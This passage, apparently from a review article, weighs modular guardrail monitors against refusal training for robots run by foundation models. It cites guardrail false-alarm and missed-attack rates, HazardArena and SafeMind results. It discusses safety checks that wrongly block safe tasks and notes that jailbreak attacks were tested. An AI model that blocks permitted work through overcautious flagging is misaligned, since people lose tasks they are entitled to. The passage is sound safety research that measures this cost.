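All of these defences leave the robot's own model unchanged. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for this approach, with separate modules that monitor the robot and intervene when needed. It distinguishes three kinds of safety. Action safety means a movement is physically possible and stays within limits. Decision safety means the action makes sense in its context, and human-centred safety means it fits what people intend and expect.

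The argument for separate modules is strongest where a plan can pass one kind of safety check and fail another. A collision filter would let a robot pour water on a laptop, and a language model that can recognise that as harmful is a poor judge of whether the robot's arm will hit a shelf. A robot's owner can also add a module to a closed planner without access to the planner's weights, and can replace the module without retraining anything.

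Wang and colleagues also claim that guardrails don't affect how the agent handles safe instructions. This is true of the model inside the agent but not of the agent as a whole, since the false-alarm rates they report show that guardrails flag some safe instructions as unsafe.

The best evidence for training the model itself comes from HazardArena, where π0 completed almost no dangerous tasks after refusal training and its performance on safe tasks barely changed. No guardrail in the October test did nearly as well on both. But the two results are not directly comparable, because HazardArena's dangerous tasks didn't include jailbreaks and resembled the ones used in training. None of these experiments compares a guardrail with a retrained model on the same robot against the same attacks.

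Changing how the model reasons, without retraining it, has had mixed effects on task completion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes IS-Bench, a set of 161 household scenarios in which the agent must handle risks in the right order. On these scenarios, asking agents to reason about safety step by step made them safer but often reduced task completion. *SafeMind* divides an agent's reasoning into four stages where hazards can arise, and reports that its own agent was safer than strong alternatives while completing about as many tasks.

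"Necessary" therefore seems too strong for what the experiments have established, though using both approaches looks sensible. A trained model can prevent most of the harm without delaying every task, and a guardrail can catch some of what training missed. But false alarms add up. The position paper proposes "conservatism allocation", or deciding how cautious each layer should be instead of making them all as strict as possible.

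Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard and AgentSpec separately, so the effect of combining them can only be estimated. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard, which checked instructions, wrongly blocked 2.68% of safe tasks, and AgentSpec, which checked actions, wrongly blocked 3.36%. Together they would wrongly block at most about 6%. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 32% of attacks, compared with 40% for Llama Guard alone. That would be a modest gain with roughly twice the false alarms.
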